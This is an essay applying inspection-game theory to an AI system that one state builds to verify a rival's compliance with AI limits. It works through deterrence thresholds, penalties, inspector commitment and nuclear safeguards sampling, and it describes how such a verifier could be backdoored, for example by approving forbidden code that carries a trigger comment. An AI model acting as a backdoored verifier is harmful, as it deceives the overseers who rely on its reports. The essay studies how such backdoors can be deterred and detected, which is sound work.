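# Inspection Games and Deterrence When the Verifier Itself May Be Compromised

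## A verifier built by a rival

An inspection game is a mathematical model of a contest between a party that has agreed to rules it might profit from breaking and an inspector with limited means of checking its conduct. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, dates the first serious attempts at such models to the early 1960s, when the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned studies of how to inspect for treaty violations. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) lists later uses, including tax auditing, fare evasion and environmental pollution. The usual model assumes that the inspected party may cheat and that nobody has tampered with the inspector's instrument, though it may be imprecise.

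Artificial intelligence (AI) could upset that assumption. Suppose two rival states agree to limit some kind of AI development and use an AI system to check compliance. One of the states built the system, so the other must decide whether to rely on its reports, knowing that the rival may have hidden something inside. Even if no examination of the system can settle whether it did, a modest chance of discovery combined with a heavy penalty might give the rival enough reason to build the system honestly.

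### Why an AI system would do the checking

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) defines verification mechanisms as processes or tools that give one party greater confidence that another is following agreed rules, typically by detecting violations. Its main example is a bilateral agreement between the United States and China. People can do much of the checking it discusses, such as counting chips in a data center or interviewing researchers. Checking is harder when the evidence is secret. To find out whether a laboratory is using a forbidden training method, someone has to read its code, and no state wants a rival's inspectors to read its most valuable code.

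An AI system could do the reading instead. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, lists this idea among 28 candidate mechanisms. An AI would screen all production and research code at the organizations most able to break the agreement, and might pass on only its findings to human inspectors, for instance that a piece of code implements a novel training algorithm. Scher and Thiergart had earlier sketched an "evaluations bot" that would run experiments on a state's AI model, with direct access to the model's inner workings, and release only a harmless final result. They estimated that the necessary research would take one to four years and said the approach depended on AI systems that are competent, trustworthy and robust to adversaries. Scher also warns that an AI reviewing code might itself be trying to sabotage verification.

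The two states would build the evaluations bot jointly. A system that only one of them built is harder to trust, but that case could easily arise. A capable reviewer needs a capable model, and one state may be well ahead of the other. A state may also refuse to let its rival's model into its laboratories, for fear of what the model would leak, and offer its own model instead.

A *verifier* is a system, here usually a machine-learning model, that reports whether a party has kept agreed rules. The *builder* is the state that made it, and the *recipient* is the rival that must decide whether to rely on it. A *backdoor* is a hidden feature planted to make the verifier give a wrong report when its builder wants one. For example, a code reviewer with a backdoor might approve any file that contains a certain innocuous comment and judge every other file correctly. The builder's engineers would then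 put that comment into the forbidden code. A backdoor could also raise false alarms about the recipient, but the main fear is that the verifier will miss its builder's violations.

A backdoor is intentional by definition. A verifier that misses a violation because its training data held few examples of that kind has a defect, not a backdoor, even if the recipient cannot tell the difference. Intent therefore affects what counts as a *false alarm*, which is an accusation or alarm against a party that kept the rules. A verifier can raise one by reporting a breach of the agreed limits that did not happen, and a recipient can raise one by mistaking an accidental defect in the verifier for a planted one.

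### What a game is

In game theory, a *game* is any situation in which each party's outcome depends on its own choices and the others'. A *strategy* is a complete plan for playing, which may include choosing at random with fixed probabilities. A *payoff* is a number that expresses how much a party values an outcome. The *expected payoff* of a choice is the average of its possible payoffs, each weighted by its probability. For example, an even chance of gaining 10 or losing 90 has an expected payoff of −40. An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each party, in which no party can do better by changing only its own strategy.

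Avenhaus illustrates the idea with ticket checks on Munich's public transport. A passenger either pays or rides free, and the transport authority either checks that passenger or does not. If the authority checked everybody, everybody would pay, and the money spent on checks would bring in no fines. If it checked nobody, passengers would have no reason to pay. Neither side can settle on one fixed choice, so in equilibrium both act at random and some passengers still cheat. The authority checks a share of passengers equal to the fare divided by the fine. With an invented fare of 3 and a fine of 60, it checks 5 percent of passengers, which makes the average cost of riding free (5 percent of 60) equal to the fare. Avenhaus reports that the real figures for Munich came close to this rule.

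The probability that a rival's verifier contains a backdoor depends on the rival's reasoning. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* illustrates this kind of dependence with poker and chess, where a player who foresees the opponent's best reply does much better than one who assumes that the opponent will make a given move with a given probability. The recipient of a suspect verifier cannot look up a fixed rate of backdoors, as a buyer might look up the failure rate of a pump, because the builder decides whether to plant one and can take into account how hard the recipient will look. Avenhaus and Krieger (2020), in *Inspection Games over Time*, exclude quality control from inspection games because no adversary is behind a faulty product.

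### Two violations instead of one

In the basic arms control model that Avenhaus sets out, an inspected state receives 0 if it keeps the rules, suffers a loss if it breaks them and is detected, and makes a gain if it breaks them undetected. The inspector does best when no violation occurs, and loses more from an undetected violation than from a detected one. The probability that inspections miss a violation is called the *non-detection probability*, written β. In equilibrium, the state keeps the rules if β is low enough, given its possible gain and loss, and breaks them if β is too high.

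False alarms complicate this result. Suppose they occur with some fixed probability and harm both sides. If the state were certain to keep the rules, the inspector would have nothing to detect and would only risk a false alarm, so it would stop inspecting. The state could then break the rules safely, and the inspector would have to start inspecting again. Avenhaus shows that steady compliance is therefore no longer an equilibrium, and that the state breaks the rules some of the time even when inspections are fairly accurate.

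All these errors, however, are accidents that the inspected state did not cause, and both sides know how often they occur. The same holds for more elaborate models. *Recursive Inspection Games* describes one in which the inspector spreads a limited number of visits over a longer series of periods, while the inspected party counts the visits and chooses when to commit a violation. That party can exploit the gaps between inspections but cannot alter what an inspection finds.

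A builder does have such means, so it must decide both whether to break the agreed limits and whether to plant a backdoor, which gives four combinations.

| Builder's conduct | Honest verifier | Verifier with a backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the limits | Reports compliance, apart from false alarms | Reports compliance; the backdoor stays unused |
| Breaks the limits | Reports a violation, except with probability β | Reports compliance whenever the builder wishes |

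The two entries on the right differ in the harm done but look the same to the recipient. A builder that plants a backdoor but keeps to the limits has gained little so far, but the backdoor gives it the option to break them whenever it chooses. Planting the backdoor therefore has to count as a violation in itself. The verifier is supposed to detect a breach of the limits, but the recipient must detect the backdoor some other way.

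A possible backdoor also changes what β means. Suppose a verifier misses 5 percent of violations in tests, and the recipient thinks there is a one-in-five chance that it contains a backdoor. An honest verifier would miss 5 percent of breaches, while a backdoored one would miss a breach whenever the builder wanted it to. The average is 0.8 × 5 percent plus 0.2 × 100 percent, or 24 percent, nearly five times the tested figure. Even 24 percent is probably too low, because a builder that intends to break the limits has the most reason to plant a backdoor. The verifier is therefore most likely to miss the breaches that matter most.

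In earlier arms control, inspectors could use measurements when they couldn't trust an object's appearance. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) cites the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned the SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25. The two looked identical from outside but had different warheads. In such cases, inspectors rely on physical measurements that trained experts on either side can validate independently. The paper finds no counterpart for AI. Researchers are trying to reverse-engineer neural networks into parts that people can understand, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that experts in general would accept as conclusive.

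Testing a model from outside, by feeding it inputs and examining its outputs, does not fill the gap. *AI Integrity* (2026) judges such tests inadequate and unlikely to uncover even basic backdoors, and cryptographers have proved, under standard assumptions, that the tests cannot detect some backdoors. *AI Integrity* also recommends that developers keep cryptographically signed records of each version of a model so that they can detect unauthorized changes. This is sensible protection against intruders, but it does little for a recipient who suspects the developer, because the signature would certify the version the developer intended, including any backdoor.

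Two other approaches reduce the dependence on a rival's verifier, though neither removes it. One is to use an instrument so simple that neither side has to trust the other's processors. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway device that records a digital fingerprint of all data entering and leaving a data center, so that the owner can later show that its declared work accounts for the traffic. The device can expose undeclared work, but it is hard to judge whether declared work breaks a rule, such as one about forbidden research, without a capable model or a human reader. The other approach is to keep separate sources of information. Under the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the United States and China would each run an independent verification effort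 building on its own intelligence services. A spy or a whistleblower may still report a breach that a backdoor hides from one instrument.

### The payoffs of the running example

Suppose honest building is worth 0 to the builder, and an undiscovered backdoor brings a *gain* of g = 10. The gain covers everything the builder wins by planting the backdoor, including the breaches it conceals. A backdoor that leads to punishment brings a *penalty* of L = 90, so its payoff is −90. The penalty covers whatever the builder would lose compared with honest building, such as trade, reputation or the benefits of the agreement itself.

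The numbers are illustrative, not measured, and their units are arbitrary because only the ratio between them affects decisions. The nine-to-one ratio is an assumption about how severely the recipient and its allies can punish a builder, and real penalties may be much smaller. The example also omits intermediate outcomes, in which the recipient discovers a backdoor but cannot prove that anyone planted it, or proves it but fails to punish the builder.

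### Deterrence and assurance

Deterrence and assurance are easily confused. *Deterrence* holds when planting a backdoor has a lower expected payoff for the builder than building the verifier honestly. *Assurance* is the recipient's justified confidence that this particular verifier has no backdoor, whatever the builder's incentives were.

Writers on verification usually want both assurance and deterrence. Scher describes verification as whatever could make one party "justifiably more confident" that another is keeping the rules. This is close to assurance, although it concerns conduct in general rather than the instrument. Avenhaus and Krieger take the inspector's main objective, deterring violations "by the risk of early detection", from an International Atomic Energy Agency document. The two aims can diverge widely when a rival builds the verifier.

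Suppose that the recipient has a test that finds a planted backdoor 20 percent of the time and never raises a false alarm, and that every discovery leads to punishment. With the payoffs above, planting has an expected payoff of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 90 = −10. Building honestly has a payoff of 0, so the test deters planting (the next section derives the exact threshold). The same test provides little assurance that a verifier is clean. A backdoored verifier passes 80 percent of the time and a clean one always passes, so if the recipient initially thinks a backdoor is 30 percent likely and the test finds nothing, the probability falls only to 0.24/0.94, or about 26 percent.

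A recipient who knows these payoffs has good reason to start below 30 percent, since a rational builder would not have planted anything. Deterrence could then stand in for assurance, but this reasoning is only as good as the recipient's estimate of its rival's payoffs. If a concealed lead in AI were worth 500 to the builder instead of 10, planting would have an expected payoff of 382 under the same test, and a recipient who had assumed 10 would see no sign of its mistake. The builder's beliefs matter too. A test that the builder wrongly thinks effective may deter it, but the test itself gives the recipient no assurance.

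Assurance can also exist without deterrence. If the recipient could rebuild the verifier from code and data after examining every line, it would not need to consider how much the builder wanted to cheat. This matters because a state that builds a verifier consists of agencies with their own interests. An intelligence service that planted a backdoor without telling its government would be weighing its own gain against a penalty that fell largely on others.

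## The deterrence condition

Write p for the *discovery probability*, the chance that the recipient finds a planted backdoor within a stated period, such as the years in which the verifier is in use. Assume for now that discovery wipes out the builder's gain and always leads to punishment. A builder that plants a backdoor then wins g with probability 1 − p and loses L with probability p, so its expected payoff is

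(1 − p)g − pL.

Honest building pays 0, so planting is the worse choice when (1 − p)g is smaller than pL. Adding pg to both sides turns this into g < p(g + L), and dividing by g + L gives the *deterrence condition*:

p > g/(g + L).

In the running example g is 10 and L is 90, so the threshold is 10/100, or 10 percent. At exactly that probability the builder's expected gain, 0.9 × 10 = 9, equals its expected loss, 0.1 × 90 = 9, so it has no reason to prefer either course. The test in the previous section found a backdoor 20 percent of the time, which is twice the threshold. Avenhaus and Krieger use the same expression for the expected payoff of a state that breaks the rules under inspection, with the non-detection probability β in place of 1 − p.

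Only the ratio of the penalty to the gain affects the threshold.

| Penalty relative to gain (L/g) | Penalty if the gain is 10 | Discovery probability needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 2.5 | above 80% |
| 1 | 10 | above 50% |
| 3 | 30 | above 25% |
| 9 | 90 | above 10% |
| 19 | 190 | above 5% |
| 99 | 990 | above 1% |

Heavier penalties bring diminishing returns. Raising the penalty from one to nine times the gain lowers the threshold by 40 percentage points, but raising it from nine to 99 times the gain lowers it by only 9 more.

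The threshold rises if the builder can keep its gain after being caught. Suppose the backdoor has already allowed it to finish a forbidden training run, and the punishment takes away 90 but cannot undo the run. A caught builder then ends up with 10 − 90 = −80, and the threshold becomes 10/90, or about 11 percent. This change is small, but keeping the gain is decisive when the punishment is light. If the punishment takes away only 8, the builder is still ahead by 2 when caught, so even certain discovery would not deter it.

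False alarms also raise the threshold, because they make honesty less attractive. *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992) includes them by giving an honest party an expected loss of αf, where α is the probability of a false alarm and f is the loss it causes. The condition becomes p > (g + αf)/(g + L). If the recipient's test wrongly accuses 5 percent of honest builders, and each of them loses 20 as a result, the threshold rises from 10 to 11 percent. If the test accused honest builders as often as guilty ones, and the punishment were the same for both, builders would have no reason to be honest.

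### What the threshold assumes

The recipient has to know the payoffs, though an upper limit on the gain is enough. With a penalty of 90, a 20 percent chance of discovery deters any builder whose gain is below 22.5. The recipient can therefore underestimate a gain by a factor of two without harm, but not by a factor of three. Even an upper limit may be hard to establish. Avenhaus and Krieger write that in many applications analysts can estimate such payoffs only very roughly or not at all, and they recall a dispute about this at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programs. Agency administrators tried to set a single required detection probability, and the statistician Carl Bennett commented that they were "looking for a technical solution of a political problem". Setting a required probability for one state amounts to making an assumption about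 that state's gains and losses, but this equivalence does not hold for several states with different incentives.

The condition also assumes that the builder is risk neutral, meaning it cares only about the average outcome. Governments may not think this way. One that expects to fall from power if its country falls behind in AI may regard a loss of 90 as hardly worse than a loss of 30, since it would lose power either way. If it treats the loss as 30, its threshold is 10/40, or 25 percent. A cautious government that gives extra weight to the worst outcome would have a threshold below 10 percent.

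Finally, the builder in this model decides only once. In reality, it might deliver a new version of the verifier every year and learn from what the recipient had missed. If it planted a backdoor in each of five versions, and each had an independent 10 percent chance of discovery, the chance of at least one discovery would be 41 percent. That would not necessarily deter the builder, because its gains would accumulate as well.

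### Inspection as a choice

So far p has been fixed, but the recipient decides how hard to look, and its willingness to look depends on whether it expects to find anything. Inspection games began with a version of this problem. In 1962, Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation set out the basic game behind *Recursive Inspection Games* in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*. In that game, an inspector has fewer visits than there are periods, and the other side counts the visits.

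The smallest case has two periods and one visit. Suppose the violator gains 1 from a successful violation and loses 1 if caught. It would wait if the inspector always came in the first period, and act at once if the inspector always came in the second. Let x be the probability of a visit in the first period. Violating immediately has an expected payoff of (1 − x) − x, or 1 − 2x. Waiting has an expected payoff of x, because the second period is safe only if the inspector has already used its visit. The inspector's best choice is x = 1/3, which makes the two payoffs equal, but the violator still expects to gain 1/3. A larger penalty reduces the need for an early visit. With n ≥ 2 periods left and one visit, the inspector should come in the current period with probability 1/(n + L/g), where L is the violator's loss if caught and g is its gain if successful.

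Dresher's game is *zero-sum*, so whatever one side loses, the other wins. Michael Maschler dropped this assumption in a 1966 paper. He argued that a caught violation is bad for the inspector too, because it means the inspection regime has failed.

In *Recursive Inspection Games*, Bernhard von Stengel extends the model to several violations with different rewards, such as repeated thefts of nuclear material in which the last one completes the quantity for a bomb. The games are "recursive" because each period leaves a smaller game of the same kind, so they can be solved from the smallest up. Von Stengel proves that if the penalty for each violation is proportional to its reward, the inspector's best schedule depends only on how many periods and visits remain, not on how many violations have already succeeded. This helps an inspector that cannot know what it has missed. A recipient that did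 not examine last year's version of the verifier is in the same position.

These models limit the number of visits, but a visit does not reduce the inspector's payoff. The simplest game in which inspection does reduce it gives each side two choices. The builder either builds the verifier honestly or plants a backdoor, and the recipient either examines the verifier or accepts it unexamined. In this example, an examination lowers the recipient's payoff by 1 and always finds a backdoor if there is one. An undiscovered backdoor lowers the recipient's payoff by 25, and a discovered one lowers it by 5 because of the disruption and the need to find another verifier. Each cell of the table gives the recipient's payoff first and the builder's second.

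| | Builder is honest | Builder plants a backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient examines | −1, 0 | −6, −90 |
| Recipient does not examine | 0, 0 | −25, 10 |

Game theorists say that both sides "move at once" when each chooses without knowing the other's choice. The term applies here even though building comes before examining, because the recipient cannot see what the builder did.

As with the ticket checks in Munich, no pair of fixed choices is stable, so in equilibrium both sides choose at random. Each side's probabilities must leave the other indifferent between its two options.

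The builder is indifferent between planting a backdoor and not planting one when the recipient examines with probability 10 percent, the threshold from the deterrence condition. The recipient is indifferent between examining and not examining when the expected benefit of examining equals its cost, which is 1. Discovering a backdoor saves the recipient 20, so if q is the probability of a backdoor, 20q = 1 and q is 5 percent. *Residual Deterrence* (Dilmé and Garrett, 2015) solves the same game in general form for a regulator and a firm. The regulator inspects with probability equal to the firm's gain from offending divided by the sum of that gain and the penalty. The firm offends with probability equal to the cost of inspecting divided by the regulator's reward for a conviction.

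A less reliable examination leads to more backdoors. If it finds a backdoor only 20 percent of the time, the recipient has to examine with probability 50 percent to bring the overall chance of discovery to 10 percent. Examining when there is a backdoor now has an expected benefit of only 4, so the recipient is willing to examine only if a backdoor is more likely, and the equilibrium probability of planting rises from 5 to 25 percent. The same test would have deterred every backdoor if the builder had been certain that the recipient would use it.

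### Tsebelis on heavier penalties

Suppose the recipient and its allies raise the penalty from 90 to 190. According to the deterrence condition, this should help, because the threshold falls to 5 percent. Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, argues that the higher penalty does not reduce violations in the simultaneous game. The recipient examines with probability 5 percent instead of 10, and the builder still plants a backdoor with probability 5 percent.

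This is because in equilibrium the builder plants with a probability that keeps the recipient indifferent between examining and not examining. That probability depends on the recipient's payoffs, which don't include the penalty. The recipient's probability of examining does depend on the penalty, because it has to keep the builder indifferent. Rauhut (2015), in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, calls this a "strategic incentive effect", meaning that each side's incentives change only the other side's behavior. In the example, the heavier penalty does not benefit the recipient either. The recipient spends less on examinations but misses more of the backdoors, and its expected payoff stays at −1.25.

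Tsebelis's example is a driver in a hurry who wonders whether the police are nearby. The driver cannot treat the chance of meeting police as fixed, like the chance of rain, because the police patrol less when drivers slow down. Tsebelis calls this mistake the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, after the castaway who behaved as if he were alone until he found a footprint. He grants that a higher fine may reduce speeding for a time, but the police then notice that they are catching fewer people and cut their patrols, and speeding returns to its old level.

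Rewards for good conduct have the same effect as fines, so extra trade benefits for an honest builder would also reduce examinations rather than backdoors. Tsebelis concludes that reducing violations requires changing the inspector's payoffs. If better tools cut the cost of an examination from 1 to 0.2, the probability of a backdoor falls from 5 percent to 1 percent. Verifiers therefore have reason to spend on cheaper and more reliable examination methods before negotiating larger sanctions.

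Tsebelis applies the result to economic sanctions between states. If the target loses less from the sanctions than it gains from its conduct, it will continue. If it loses more, the simultaneous game applies and the exact size of the sanctions stops mattering. He also argues that the equilibrium still holds when the players know only their own payoffs, when they merely repeat whatever worked better last time, and when each has more than two options.

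### Objections and experiments

The penalty has no effect on violations only because it is left out of the inspector's payoffs. In practice it often affects them. Dilmé and Garrett point out that setting the agency's reward for a conviction equal to the firm's penalty lets their model represent an agency that collects the fines. A higher fine then makes inspection more profitable, so offending has to become rarer to keep the agency indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting. Between states, a harsher penalty is more likely to make violations more common, because a recipient that cuts off trade with the builder also hurts itself. If imposing a harsher penalty reduced the recipient's payoff by an additional 10, its gain from discovery would fall from 20 to 10, and the equilibrium probability of a backdoor would double to 10 percent.

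Tsebelis's argument also requires an inspector that prefers not to inspect when nobody is cheating. A recipient might want to examine a verifier even if nobody had tampered with it, to catch accidental defects that would make it miss violations. If that benefit is enough to justify the examination, the recipient examines every verifier and the builder faces a fixed p. The deterrence condition then applies as derived, and a heavier penalty does deter.

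Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis (1990) disagreed over the model itself in *Crime and Punishment*, an exchange that followed the article. Bianco wanted a repeated game instead of a single encounter. Repetition can change behavior, but it need not restore the deterrent effect of heavy penalties. Dilmé and Garrett study a regulator that faces a long series of firms, each of which acts once and sees only the record of past convictions. If the regulator can move its staff in and out of inspection without cost, play repeats the single encounter. If such moves are costly, a regulator that has just caught a firm keeps inspecting for a while, and other firms refrain from offending. A higher penalty reduces offending at first. In the long run, the regulator inspects less and convicts fewer firms, so these periods of deterrence become rarer and average offending rises. Dilmé and Garrett add that this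 prediction is sensitive to the details of the model.

Another objection is that people may not reason the way the equilibrium requires. Rauhut (2009), in *Higher Punishment, Less Control?*, introduced a laboratory experiment to test the prediction that heavier punishment reduces inspection and leaves crime unchanged. Its game has the same structure as the table above. An offender gains if nobody inspects and loses if somebody does, while an inspector earns a reward for a catch and loses money on a fruitless inspection. Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, concluded from laboratory work that punishment reduces crime because people think through the other side's reasoning only partly. A would-be offender who hears of a higher penalty and assumes that inspections will continue as before has a good reason not to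 offend.

How far this carries over to states is uncertain. A government can employ analysts to work out how its rival will respond, which should bring it closer to equilibrium play than participants in an experiment get. But a government rarely decides whether to plant a backdoor in a treaty verifier, and a recipient may take years to change its examination budget. The temporary fall in violations that Tsebelis allows for could then last as long as the agreement. The experiments give some reason to expect heavier penalties to help, but they do not show by how much.

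### Inspector leadership

The problem in the simultaneous game is that the recipient is free to stop examining. The builder knows that the recipient would do so, to save money, if the builder were certain to be honest. The recipient can avoid this problem through *inspector leadership*, in which the inspector (here the recipient) announces a randomized inspection plan and is bound to it before the other side acts. Maschler introduced the idea into inspection games in 1966. Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (2002) describe leadership as a natural fit for these games in their survey *Inspection games*. One reason, given in *Recursive Inspection Games*, is that only the inspector can lead, since a party with a duty to obey the rules cannot openly announce that it will break them.

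Suppose the recipient commits to examining with probability 11 percent. A builder that plants a backdoor now expects 0.89 × 10 − 0.11 × 90 = −1, so it builds honestly. The recipient's expected loss falls from 1.25 to 0.11. It examines only slightly more often than the 10 percent in the simultaneous game, but the builder no longer plants backdoors because the recipient will keep examining even if the builder is honest.

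At exactly 10 percent, the builder would be indifferent between complying and planting a backdoor. Von Stengel shows that it complies in the only credible equilibrium, because the inspector could otherwise make compliance strictly better by raising the probability very slightly. A real recipient should leave a wider margin, because it loses far more by setting the probability too low than too high. If it commits to 9 percent, the builder plants a backdoor every time and the recipient's expected loss jumps to about 23. If the recipient fears that the builder's gain may be 50 rather than 10, it can commit to 36 percent with an expected loss of 0.36, still far below 1.25.

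Tsebelis claimed that his result also holds when the police choose their patrol rate first. He argued that a rate above the equilibrium level would stop all speeding, and the police would then want to reduce it. This holds if the police can change the rate later, but a binding commitment prevents the reduction. The inspection rate then stays at or just above its old equilibrium level, and violations fall to zero. A heavier penalty also becomes useful again, because it lets the recipient commit to fewer examinations without bringing back any backdoors.

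Leadership can also secure compliance despite false alarms, which made steady compliance impossible in Avenhaus's simultaneous game. Avenhaus and Okada consider an inspector that announces in advance which observations will lead to an alarm. A stricter rule catches more violations but raises more false alarms. The best rule has just enough false alarms to leave the inspected party indifferent between complying and cheating, and in equilibrium that party complies. The article reports that several international safeguards systems do notify inspected parties of their procedures.

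*Inspector Leadership* (1996), a chapter in a book on verifying data, observes that inspected parties obey the rules in the vast majority of real cases. The leadership game explains this better than the simultaneous game, which predicts a constant rate of cheating. However, this evidence is weaker than it looks because nobody can count the violations that inspectors missed.

Compliance lasts only while the inspector has inspections left. Suppose a verifier has two yearly versions and the recipient can examine only one of them. An examination always finds a backdoor if there is one. The builder sees whether an examination takes place and can plant a backdoor in at most one version. The builder's gain from a backdoor is 10, and the penalty for a discovered one is 90. The recipient loses 10 from an undiscovered backdoor and 5 from a discovered one.

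By the formula given earlier, the recipient examines the first version with probability 1/(2 + 9), or 1/11. If the recipient is not bound to this plan, the builder plants a backdoor in the first version with probability 2/3, because only a high risk makes the recipient willing to use its one examination early. If the recipient is bound, the builder leaves the first version clean. But in one case out of 11, the recipient uses its examination in the first year, and the builder can then safely plant a backdoor in the second version. Commitment reduces the overall probability of a backdoor from about 70 percent to 9 percent, and the recipient's expected loss from 6.7 to 0.9. To remove the remaining risk, the recipient would have to keep some capacity to examine every version until the verifier goes out of use.

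### Committing to examine a rival's verifier

The recipient has to announce its plan before the builder starts work. A plan published after delivery may help find a backdoor but comes too late to deter the builder from adding it. The plan also has to cover updates, since a builder that delivered a clean first version could add a backdoor later.

Randomization is useful when there are many versions, copies or components and the recipient cannot examine them all. If the agreement depends on a single verifier, a lottery over whether to examine it makes little sense. The recipient should promise a fixed amount of work on it and choose at random which parts to examine most closely. If a lottery is used, the builder must be able to check the odds. *Recursive Inspection Games* describes a hypothetical roulette wheel with a verifiable probability. Two rival states could get the same result if each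 submitted a sealed random number and they opened both together. The sum would determine what the recipient examines, so neither state could control the outcome alone.

The promise is hard to keep, because every examination of an honest verifier looks like wasted money afterwards. If an agency has searched for ten years and found nothing, its budget is easy to cut, even if its work is the reason there was nothing to find. Dilmé and Garrett doubt such promises in general because governments delegate enforcement to agencies with motives of their own, and because potential offenders may not believe what a government announces. Nuclear safeguards reduce the problem by taking the decision away from the inspector. Avenhaus and Krieger describe IAEA practice, in which states agree on the frequency and procedures of inspections and fund them accordingly. A treaty on AI could similarly fix the recipient's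 examination budget for the life of the verifier and place the money with a laboratory that the recipient's government cannot redirect from year to year.

A binding budget does not guarantee a particular discovery probability. A train inspector who asks for a ticket will almost certainly find out whether the passenger has one, but an examiner who searches a neural network may miss a backdoor. The discovery probability p is the probability that the recipient examines multiplied by the probability that an examination succeeds, and the recipient can commit only to the first. If an examination finds 20 percent of backdoors, examining with probability 55 percent gives p = 11 percent, which deters the builder in the running example. If it finds 5 percent, even examining every version gives only p = 5 percent, half the threshold.

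The recipient must also decide how much of its method to reveal. If it publishes its tests, the builder can check that they are serious, but can also design a backdoor to evade them. If it keeps them secret, the builder cannot prepare for them but may not believe that they work. A sensible compromise is to announce the budget and the odds of examination but keep the tests secret. The recipient could demonstrate its skill by testing models in which a third party has hidden backdoors and publishing its success rate, but not its method.

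## Detection probability in nuclear safeguards and auditing

Nuclear inspectors and auditors cannot check everything, but they can often calculate how likely they are to catch a violation. They count items when possible and otherwise measure quantities.

### Checking a sample of seals

Avenhaus and Krieger analyze a real inspection problem at European storage sites for spent reactor fuel. A site holds between 80 and 190 casks, each with a seal that shows whether anyone has opened it. A cask contains 19 fuel elements, each with about 8 kilograms of plutonium. The IAEA treats that amount as a *significant quantity*, roughly what might be enough for one nuclear explosive, so a violator needs to open only one cask.

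Suppose a site has 100 casks and one broken seal. Inspectors who check n seals at random find the broken one with probability n/100, so 50 checks give a probability of one half. Every cask is equally likely to be sampled, so a violator gains nothing by choosing one cask over another unless it can predict the sample. Eleven checks are enough to exceed the running example's 10 percent deterrence threshold.

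Checking one seal takes about five minutes, so checking 50 takes about four hours and ten minutes. Avenhaus and Krieger note that a one-day visit may leave only two to three hours for this work, enough for 24 to 36 seals. Further visits help if the inspectors draw a new sample each time. Two visits with 50 checks each would have a 75 percent probability of finding a seal broken before the first visit.

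If r of M seals are broken, the probability that a sample of n contains at least one of them is

1 − (1 − n/M) × (1 − n/(M − 1)) × … × (1 − n/(M − r + 1)).

Each broken seal contributes one factor, which is the chance that the sample misses that seal given that it missed the earlier ones.

| Seals checked out of 100 | 1 broken seal | 2 broken seals | 5 broken seals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 19% | 42% |
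| 30 | 30% | 51% | 84% |
| 50 | 50% | 75% | 97% |

A violation is much easier to detect when it involves many items. For a 90 percent chance of finding at least one broken seal among 100, inspectors have to check 90 seals if one is broken but only 37 if five are.

Statisticians call this method *attribute sampling*, because each item either has an attribute (here, a broken seal) or lacks it. The calculation assumes that inspectors recognize every broken seal they check and never mistake an intact seal for a broken one. *An innovative training course on sampling plans using virtual reality*, a paper on training safeguards inspectors, distinguishes the selection probability, the chance that a falsified item enters the sample, from the identification probability, the chance that the inspector then recognizes it. If inspectors recognized only 80 percent of the broken seals they checked, 50 checks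 would have a 40 percent chance of finding a single broken seal, instead of 50 percent.

### Measuring nuclear material

Inspectors cannot count powders, liquids and gases. Plants that process nuclear material in these forms rely on *material accountancy*, which resembles bookkeeping. The operator starts with the amount in the plant at the beginning of a period, adds what arrives and subtracts what leaves. The result is the book inventory, the amount that ought to be there. The operator then stops the process, cleans out the equipment and measures what is actually there. The difference is the *material unaccounted for*, or MUF:

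MUF = opening inventory + receipts − shipments − closing inventory.

Suppose a plant starts the year with 60 kilograms of plutonium, receives 340 and ships 330. It should have 70 kilograms left, but the operator finds 65, so 5 kilograms are unaccounted for. This does not prove that anybody took them, because the measurements are uncertain. The IAEA (1983), in *IAEA Safeguards: Aims, Limitations, Achievements*, put this uncertainty at about 1 percent of the material measured, or 4 kilograms for the 400 this plant handled.

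According to *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996), such statistical problems entered inspection games with the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). Earlier studies had concentrated on a nuclear test ban and paid less attention to measurement error.

The inspector has to decide how much missing material justifies an alarm. A lower threshold catches more diversions but causes more false alarms. Avenhaus and Krieger point out that the non-detection probability β generally approaches 1 as the false alarm probability α approaches 0.

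In 1933, the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved which test gives the lowest probability β of missing a diversion for a given false-alarm probability α. Their test uses the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of an observation after a diversion divided by its probability without one. The inspector raises an alarm when the ratio exceeds a cutoff, chosen so that an honest operator triggers an alarm with probability α.

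For material accountancy, the Neyman–Pearson test takes a simple form. Suppose measurement errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with standard deviation σ, and the diverted amount is μ. If the MUF is x, the likelihood ratio is

exp((μx − μ²/2)/σ²).

The ratio rises with x, so the best test is to raise an alarm when the MUF exceeds a fixed limit. The non-detection probability is then

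β = Φ(z − μ/σ).

Here Φ(y) is the share of a standard normal distribution below y, and z is the value with a share α above it. For a false alarm probability α of 5 percent, z is 1.64.

The next table applies this formula to a diversion of 8 kilograms of plutonium. For simplicity, it uses the IAEA's 1 percent as the standard deviation of the whole balance.

| Plutonium handled | Detection with 1% false alarms | Detection with 5% false alarms | Detection with 20% false alarms |
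|---|---|---|---|
| 200 kg | 95% | 99% | over 99% |
| 400 kg | 37% | 64% | 88% |
| 800 kg | 9% | 26% | 56% |

In the 400-kilogram plant, a false alarm probability of 5 percent sets the alarm limit at 6.6 kilograms, so the missing 5 kilograms would not trigger it. Larger plants are harder to check because measurement error grows with the amount handled, while the amount needed for a weapon stays the same. At 800 kilograms, an inspector who tolerates only 1 percent false alarms falls short of even the 10 percent threshold in the running example.

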